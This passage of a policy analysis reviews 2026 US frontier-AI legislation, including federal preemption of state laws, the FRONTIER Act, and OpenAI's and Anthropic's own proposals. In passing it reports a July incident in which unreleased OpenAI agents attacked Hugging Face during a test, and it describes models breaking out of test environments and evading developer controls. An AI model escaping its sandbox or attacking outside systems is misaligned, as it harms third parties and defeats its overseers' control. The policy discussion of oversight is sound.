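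Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI seems to have published a comparable review of SB 53 or of the main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act. Both groups and MIRI are absent from the list of supporters that the bill's Democratic sponsor released in July. That is weak evidence of their views, since a group can stay off such a list without opposing the bill. MIRI's review shows that a group can want a ban and still support a much weaker measure. The review also mentions no drawback of the bill, such as a limit on what states could do.

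### How preemption turned weakness into a reason to oppose

Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Someone who thinks a federal bill is too weak can still support it as a floor, because states can add what is missing. As a ceiling, the same bill could leave people less protected than before by displacing stronger state laws. It could also block future ones, which matters a great deal when the technology is changing quickly.

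In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to take their place. ARI (2025) warned that the House and Senate versions would both curb laws that set design, documentation or performance requirements for frontier AI, such as SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Both versions could also have affected many other laws on AI and algorithms.

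The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the moratorium's defeat to how its backers wrote it to fit the rules for budget bills, and says Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the proposal back.

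President Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that only Congress can displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

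The White House also pressured individual states. In February 2026 it told Utah's senate leader that HB 286, a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Because HB 286 was mostly about disclosure, the episode supports the critics' fear that companies and their allies object to more than the inconvenience of differing rules.

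There is a reasonable case for a single set of national AI rules, though it is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because only a few large companies build frontier models and the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same. According to CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

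### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two House members released a 269-page discussion draft that tried to trade preemption of state AI laws for real oversight. Members of Congress use discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favored stronger oversight. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft appeared days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models.

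The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would have needed a license from CAISI, the federal AI testing agency. They would have assessed whether a company's safety measures were good enough and whether it had followed its own rules. That went beyond any of the state laws. Bullock notes that the draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

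In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading.

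ARI released a letter in which 203 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, opposed the preemption clause. They predicted that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes his later remark that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Civil rights groups objected that the draft did nothing about AI systems that discriminate in hiring, housing or health care, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

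The words "specifically regulating", which appear in no earlier preemption statute, determined how much state law the clause would have displaced. Some commentators thought it would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In one case he cites, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do.

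The draft also defined "development" broadly enough to include all training and the decision about whether a model is safe to release. Bullock thought it would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought it might also have displaced state rules for children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. He worried even more that it would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the dangers became harder to deny.

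Bullock nonetheless gave the fullest defense of the draft from within the safety movement. He expected that powerful AI might eventually need heavy regulation and that only the federal government could carry it out. Regulators cannot build the expertise they need in a few months, so he wanted Congress to start immediately. The draft's rulemaking powers would also let officials set minimum standards for frameworks and discipline lax auditors, neither of which California could do.

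Bullock also thought doing nothing was harmful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no firm position on whether the decision was wise. But officials had improvised it under laws written for other purposes, with no fair process for the company, and he expected more decisions like it if Congress failed to act.

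Bullock still judged the draft "net-negative as written". He objected to the preemption clause and found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The whistleblower section protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported serious but legal dangers. Bullock would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on disclosure, audits and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would then have supported the draft or stayed neutral.

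Bullock reports that the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and he asked which existing bill did. That is a fair question for anyone who rejects a proposal without offering another, but the commission could be right even if every other bill was weaker.

The draft had little chance of passing in that form. By 8 June the White House was pursuing a separate package that combined preemption with measures such as online protections for children. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that Congress was unlikely to use the Obernolte-Trahan proposal to set AI policy that term.

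### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They kept the frontier safety provisions, dropped most of the rest and narrowed the preemption clause. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets three tiers for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.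 It must also hire a licensed IVO to judge, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate.

The two preemption clauses differ in scope and duration.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
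| What states may still do | Apply general laws, and regulate AI products from release onward | Apply general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies |
| How long the limit lasts | Three years | No end date |
| What happens to the audits | IVO rules also expire after three years | IVO rules have no end date |

The new clause is much closer to the one-to-one trade that Bullock had asked for, but it would still displace the main state frontier laws. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Because the bill does not define "new", there is some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force.

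The FRONTIER Act differs from the June draft in one way that favors the critics. The June draft would probably have stopped a state from reviving the main duty in SB 1047, which was not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That duty does not fit neatly into any of the three areas in the FRONTIER Act, so a state might be able to impose it. A company could argue that the act protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules place no obligations on developers concerning training or release, and a court would have to decide.

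ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised three objections to the new preemption clause. Preemption would start immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. Preemption would also never expire, and loose drafting might extend it to state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

The bill's text supports the objection about timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the day the department licensed the first IVO able to take on work. Even if officials met every deadline, about a year and a half could pass between the loss of state audit rules and the first federal assessment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which praised the bill overall, made the same point and asked Congress to leave state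 laws in place until their replacements were ready. Congress could easily fix this by setting a later start date for preemption.

The worry about patients and consumers also has some basis. The bill's incident reporting section covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and not all of its examples are catastrophic. A hospital chatbot that gave dangerous advice might count. The preemption's lack of an end date is harder to judge, because the federal protections would no longer expire either. Permanent preemption is a bad bargain only if Congress fails to keep the federal rules up to date. ARI considers that a serious risk because federal laws are so hard to amend.

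### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Commerce Secretary would hold this power. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order on the basis of fresh findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

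The Secretary could use this power only if there were a present or impending danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours as a loss of control, even though it occurred during a test. But to stop work on the model, the Secretary would have had to find that the model threatened far worse harm than the attack had caused.

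The Commerce Secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the President could not. This would prevent another improvised order like the one against Fable 5, if officials justified it by citing such a risk. But the Secretary would not be required to act. In his review of the June draft, Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

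Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable when its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, and except in an emergency, the developer makes that judgment. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that companies with strong incentives to release risky models would be weighing the costs and benefits themselves. The bill also sets no maximum probability of disaster, so a company that expected its model to cure diseases could justify a considerable chance of one. Simeon Campos had found the same omission in Anthropic's first scaling policy.

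An IVO would check the judgment of the very largest companies. If it found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it does not directly require the company to follow the IVO's advice. The power Bullock had found missing from the June draft would therefore depend on those rules. If the IVO saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

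The FRONTIER Act does more than earlier bills to address unreleased models. Large developers would normally have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and IVOs would assess those risks too. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But it applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it would meet neither condition.

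Training remains the least regulated stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to register before developing a frontier model, but no official would have to approve the training run. Outsiders would rely heavily on employees to learn what was happening, yet the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. ARI objected to the omission, which is odd in a bill that lets the public report safety incidents in confidence.

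### The case for the FRONTIER Act

Some of the draft's critics changed their overall verdict after it was revised. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode called it meaningfully better than the draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office chose favorable comments, but Bullock's change of verdict is significant because he had set out his conditions before the bill appeared, and Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause as he had asked.

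Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case for passing the bill. He likes that Congress would set the goal and leave the technical methods to licensed experts, who could update them as AI changed, because standards written into the law might soon be obsolete. He also argues that the burden would match the danger, since only the largest companies would face the full assessment and most AI companies would face no new rules. King adds that states would keep their general authority over how people use AI.

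King's argument depends on IVOs staying independent. He expects competition to reward them for good work, because no developer would want one that was slow or incompetent. But a company in a hurry may also see a thorough assessor as slow, which is the incentive Bullock saw in the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act has a remedy that the Illinois law lacks. Commerce would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or, in most cases, one that had approved a model with inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the license would have to be the main deterrent.

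King himself would close two loopholes. First, a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion, earn almost nothing and avoid IVO assessment. It would not even have to publish a safety framework, because the "large" tier also requires revenue. King would require a company to pass only one of the thresholds. Second, the bill lets Commerce raise the 10²⁶ limit on training calculations but not lower it. If researchers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models. King wants Commerce to be able to lower the limit and to cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

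These are repairs to a bill that King wants the House to pass. ARI also asked for changes and offered to keep working with the sponsors. They disagree mostly about how many flaws Congress must fix before passing it. Neither position addresses the prohibition advocates' objection that an IVO may have no reliable way to tell whether a model is safe.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The bill is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In August, a staff member of the Alliance for Secure AI warned in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the dispute over preemption could prevent any federal action.

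On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal protections a minimum rather than a maximum, so states could keep stronger laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

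A federal floor would remove reform critics' main reason to oppose the bill, but other problems could remain. Trahan has not released the full text, and it could be hard to decide which state laws count as "more protective". For example, a state might require stricter audits than the federal law but weaker incident reports. Industry might also lose interest in a bill that left state rules different from one another. The reported changes do not include a lower threshold for emergency orders.

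Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set federal minimums that states could exceed. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce the revised version in the next Congress.

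## Why did companies' own 2026 legislative proposals fail to satisfy the critics?

While Congress worked on its bills, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in June 2026 for mandatory federal rules on frontier AI. In October, the press learned that Anthropic was showing legislators a draft bill. OpenAI's plan let the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to release it. Anthropic's June plan described ways for the government to block such a model, but its October bill would have limited that power to narrow emergencies and displaced state laws. Prohibition advocates objected more broadly that companies could keep building toward superintelligence under any of these proposals.

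| | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads the government to act | A company plans to release one of the most capable models | A company skips or obstructs a required evaluation, or someone finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A model poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
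| Who makes the final decision | The company | An agency or a court, depending on which option legislators choose | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the government can do | Test the model and recommend safeguards | Fine the company, bar further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use | Suspend the model's release or use, including use inside the company |

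### OpenAI's plan for testing without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. The company wanted Congress to adopt nationally the rules that California, New York and Illinois had developed, and to bar states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Companies would assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire outside auditors each year and report critical incidents. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to test the most capable models before release.

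CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could still release the model. OpenAI argued that a strong system draws on several sources of expertise and should not depend on one gatekeeper. Fatima Faisal Khan, who analyzed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, accepted that there are good reasons not to let a government censor decide whether a company can release a model. But Khan considered the company's freedom to release the model anyway the weakest point of the design when it comes to catastrophes, because holding a company liable after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

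If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release its model, so the rule would be least effective when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggested a limited extension instead.

Much of the plan also depended on tests that nobody had developed. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI proposed that CAISI work out the measurements with the companies. Khan warned that whoever defines the measure of self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. Even simpler definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers. Under the plan, Congress might also displace state laws before the federal system was ready, a problem that ARI later found in the FRONTIER Act.

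OpenAI wrote its proposed incident reporting rule to cover "deployed models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month were unreleased, so a rule with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

OpenAI's position continued to shift. On 9 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, according to the Malone News blog post *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The post treats such calls as regulatory capture and compares OpenAI to the big Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection in 1906 as long as taxpayers covered the cost.

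### Why Anthropic wanted more than disclosure

On 10 June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic now wanted more than the disclosure laws it had supported. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know how, and a law passed too early could create pointless work and miss the real risks. Amodei said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own scaling policy. He wrote that when a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter least can easily take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws such as SB 53, which would produce evidence for better rules later.

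Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Disclosure can warn people about such a model but does not stop anyone from releasing it. Amodei wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He thought stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, if models came to resemble nuclear material that terrorists could turn into weapons, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

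Amodei conceded a good deal to the critics of SB 53. He wrote that disclosure laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", and he worried that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. His preference for waiting until a danger takes shape works only if the early signs are mild enough to survive. That was true of the software vulnerabilities, but prohibition advocates doubt it would be true of a superintelligence that escaped human control.

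### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) set out the rules in more detail. They would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Each company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company about the size of the risks.

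A government agency could then act if the company had not published its reports or obtained an evaluation, or if the evaluator was biased, was unqualified, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. So a company that obstructed its evaluator could lose the right to release new models even if nobody had shown that any of its models were dangerous.

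That power would be substantial, but Anthropic did not recommend a specific version of it. It recommended disclosure, evaluation and security rules, but listed the power to block models under "possible approaches" that legislators could combine. One option would require the agency to sue for any remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so an official who thought the evaluator had missed something could not step in. Anthropic also suggested that governments could start with a lighter approach. All of the remedies concerned releasing or using models, so none would stop a company from training a dangerous one.

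Prohibition advocates complained that Anthropic's proposed rules would barely interfere with the company's plans. Axios expected opponents to make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

### The statements about an option to pause

Shortly before the framework appeared, Anthropic published a post called "When AI builds itself". The company warned that self-improving AI could make humans more likely to lose control, and said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Some news outlets reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Jakub Pachocki soon published a similar post, suggesting an international organization that would, among other things, let countries slow frontier development together when needed.

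ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked for a pause. It accuses both of wording their statements so that people who fear AI would hear concern, while investors and enthusiasts would hear that work was continuing at full speed. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the industry should slow down or pause, Clark began by saying that Anthropic would keep building. ControlAI also notes that in 2023 Altman urged Congress to regulate AI, in 2025 OpenAI warned that regulation would weaken America against China, and in 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois.

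ControlAI is right that the statements expressed a wish for the option to pause, not a wish to use it. Its claim that the companies meant to mislead is harder to establish. A company that believes a pause would work only if its rivals joined could sincerely write the same words, and Anthropic had used that reasoning in its February scaling policy. ControlAI also predicted that the companies' actions would hardly change. Anthropic's did change, though modestly. In November, Amodei said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

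ControlAI also judges plans for surviving superintelligence by a test it calls the "three filters". To pass, a plan must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its release, and must do so worldwide. A ControlAI staff member applied the test to Amodei's June essay and concluded that it failed all three filters.

Much of this criticism concerned Amodei's foreign policy. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The ControlAI staff member replied that both sides would then cut corners on safety to win the race. The losing side would also have a reason to attack before the coalition gained a decisive advantage, and the essay did not address that risk of war. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow to include the whole world but accepted that it might not.

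Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the essay buried loss of control in a single line among long sections on other subjects. He was criticizing its emphasis more than its policy, since Amodei had listed loss of control as one of the four dangers that every frontier model would have to be tested for. A stronger objection is that tests before release would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

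No national law could pass the three filters alone, because no country can restrict development everywhere. A bill could therefore fail them and still reduce the risk. The filters are more useful for judging a complete strategy, and Anthropic had presented its framework only as recommended near-term steps for governments.

### What Anthropic's October draft would do

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing its draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated AI research, the fourth danger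 in Anthropic's June framework, was not on the list.

The word "imminent" in the draft mattered more than the figures. In June, Anthropic had described an agency that could act on a "significant" risk, or on a company's failure to get a proper evaluation. The figures came from California's SB 53, where they help define which risks a company must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they also determined when the government could stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused harm on that scale. But the threshold concerns expected harm, so a model could cross it before hurting anyone.

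Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator the next time. Anthropic had warned about such "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

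Commerce would then have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to Commerce.

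### Could the government stop a dangerous model?

Suppose a company's model can guide an amateur through making a lethal virus, and users can easily get around its safeguards. An evaluator the company pays discovers this in a periodic review, concludes that an attack could come at any time, and tells Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce agrees and goes to court.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints comments by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the draft and described an example in which Commerce asks a court for a halt to prevent a catastrophe. Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce's view and would have to consider how a halt would harm the company. If Commerce still won, the court could suspend the model's release or its use inside the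 company. Small changes to the example could lead to a different result.

| Change to the example | Could the court halt the model? |
|---|---|
| The evaluator expects the model to become this dangerous in a year | No, because the danger is not imminent |
| A likely attack would injure 40 people and cause $900 million in damage | No, because the harm is below both thresholds |
| The model is useless for making viruses but helps criminals commit $5 billion of ordinary fraud | No, because fraud is not one of the three causes |
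| The model's only danger is that it automates the company's AI research, while still obeying its developers | No, because automated research alone is not one of the three causes |
| The company could remove the danger by limiting access to approved scientists | Probably not, because an alternative to a halt exists |

The procedure could also start too late. The 72 hours begin only when the evaluator finishes, so a danger that appeared just after one review might go unnoticed until the next, unless an employee or an incident report revealed it.

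Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) went further, but overstated the problem, when it concluded that the government could not regulate a model at all if it threatened only a few people. The government couldn't use this bill to take such a model off the market, but the testing and disclosure rules would still apply, and Anthropic says the model's maker could still be liable for the harm.

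Officials already had a faster method. Lawfare reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, within hours of the export control order in June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with officials on their concerns. Commerce also runs the export control system, so the draft's ban on action by other agencies would not obviously take this power away. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict access by foreigners, and the June order cut off Americans too only because Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. Export controls would do little about a dangerous model run inside a company by only American staff.

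### Why reform critics found the draft too weak

The draft's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which received most of the news coverage, are the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. Bullock thought the draft was weaker than that bill mainly because it gave Commerce almost no power to write detailed rules and made an emergency shutdown harder to order. He was also surprised that it did not require evaluators to have a government license. He considered licensing the minimum protection against evaluators competing to please clients, which he expected to happen in Illinois.

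Bullock saw improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including continuous auditing and better access to information. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier companies had not offered as much. But political support for AI safety had grown since July, and he wanted any new bill to go further than the FRONTIER Act.

Calvin was angrier. He thought the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law did. He objected most to a clause that appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model, even to prevent an imminent disaster. Only the federal government could then suspend a model, and it would have to meet the bill's demanding test.

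Eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked the court to halt further testing of its advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin's reading is right, the draft could have prevented states from enforcing such an order even if they won.

Anthropic said in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed that standard because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. The comparison supports him on the power to block models. He also asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face attack and still think a plan from June was enough.

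Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's draft a poor opening offer. A company usually asks for more than it expects to get, but this draft was weaker than a compromise that members of both parties had already introduced. He feared that supporters of preemption would use the last weeks of the Republican Congress to pass a similar bill, which he thought might be no better than passing nothing.

### How Anthropic defended the draft

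Anthropic's first response was to defend the bill. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a spokesperson called its policies "sensible" and said Congress should act on them. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz reproduces with his own objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill. The draft Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices did not include everything the company hoped would become law.

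Cimino said that, in exchange for preemption, the country should get a national policy generally stronger and broader than what states could achieve separately. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that did nothing to limit regulation. But he promised to revise the preemption clause so that states clearly kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

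Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it to the rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use its power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer can respond. He wanted the law to allow a halt for AI before the company responds, because losing control of a frontier model might be irreversible. He thought this especially important because the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company picks.

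Cimino was more open to changing the thresholds, which he said might need another look. He also pointed to two provisions Anthropic had put in the draft in response to the summer's incidents. One allowed a court to halt a model's internal use, and the other required companies to report when a model broke out of its test environment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz, who thought the rest of the draft was inadequate, called the power over internal use "a big improvement".

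Some of the critics gave the best defense of the weak enforcement powers. Bullock said that even someone who took safety seriously might limit the shutdown power for fear that a president would use it against a disfavored company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to withdraw its best models in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic admitted its work was extremely dangerous but was more afraid of officials who could stop it at will.

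Fear of a hostile administration is a good reason to involve a judge, but a much weaker reason to override state laws, because doing so would make companies answer mainly to that same administration.

Supporters of these proposals can also argue that a detailed plan is useful even when flawed, because others can find and fix the flaws. In June, Anthropic wrote that concrete proposals were worth publishing even where people disagreed about the details. Khan, who found many gaps in OpenAI's blueprint, thought its main contribution might be to show how much work it left for the government. Cimino's promised revisions suggest that scrutiny can improve a proposal. But Anthropic had shared the October draft privately, and the public debate began only because someone gave a copy to the press.

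### Does Anthropic lobby for what it says it wants?

By 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Bullock had become much more critical. He called the essay very good, according to Common Dreams, but said that Anthropic now had to be judged by its actions. He said it had supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which did none of the sensible things Amodei described. Bullock thought it implausible that the company had wanted a strong bill and written a weak one by mistake. He said its whole record was consistent with wanting to race toward recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

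Some of that record supports him. Three senators were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which summarizes reporting by Punchbowl. Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. That objection fits poorly with the company's June call for the government to be able to block dangerous models, though the details of the proposed power might explain it. The account relies on unnamed sources.

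But Anthropic has also supported laws that apply to itself. It endorsed SB 53 and backed a Massachusetts safety bill alongside Encode, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Even in the dispute with the senators, it pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks. Bullock's claim about the whole record is therefore too sweeping. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that Anthropic has often supported rules that make companies reveal and test what they are doing but has been much more reluctant to give officials broad power to stop them.

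Amodei said in November that one of his top priorities would be passing legislation that is based on his new principles and leaves states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock doubts it, though he says he would love to be wrong. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act could be an early test because it would also leave stronger state laws in place.

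## Would slowing AI development, short of stopping it, be enough?

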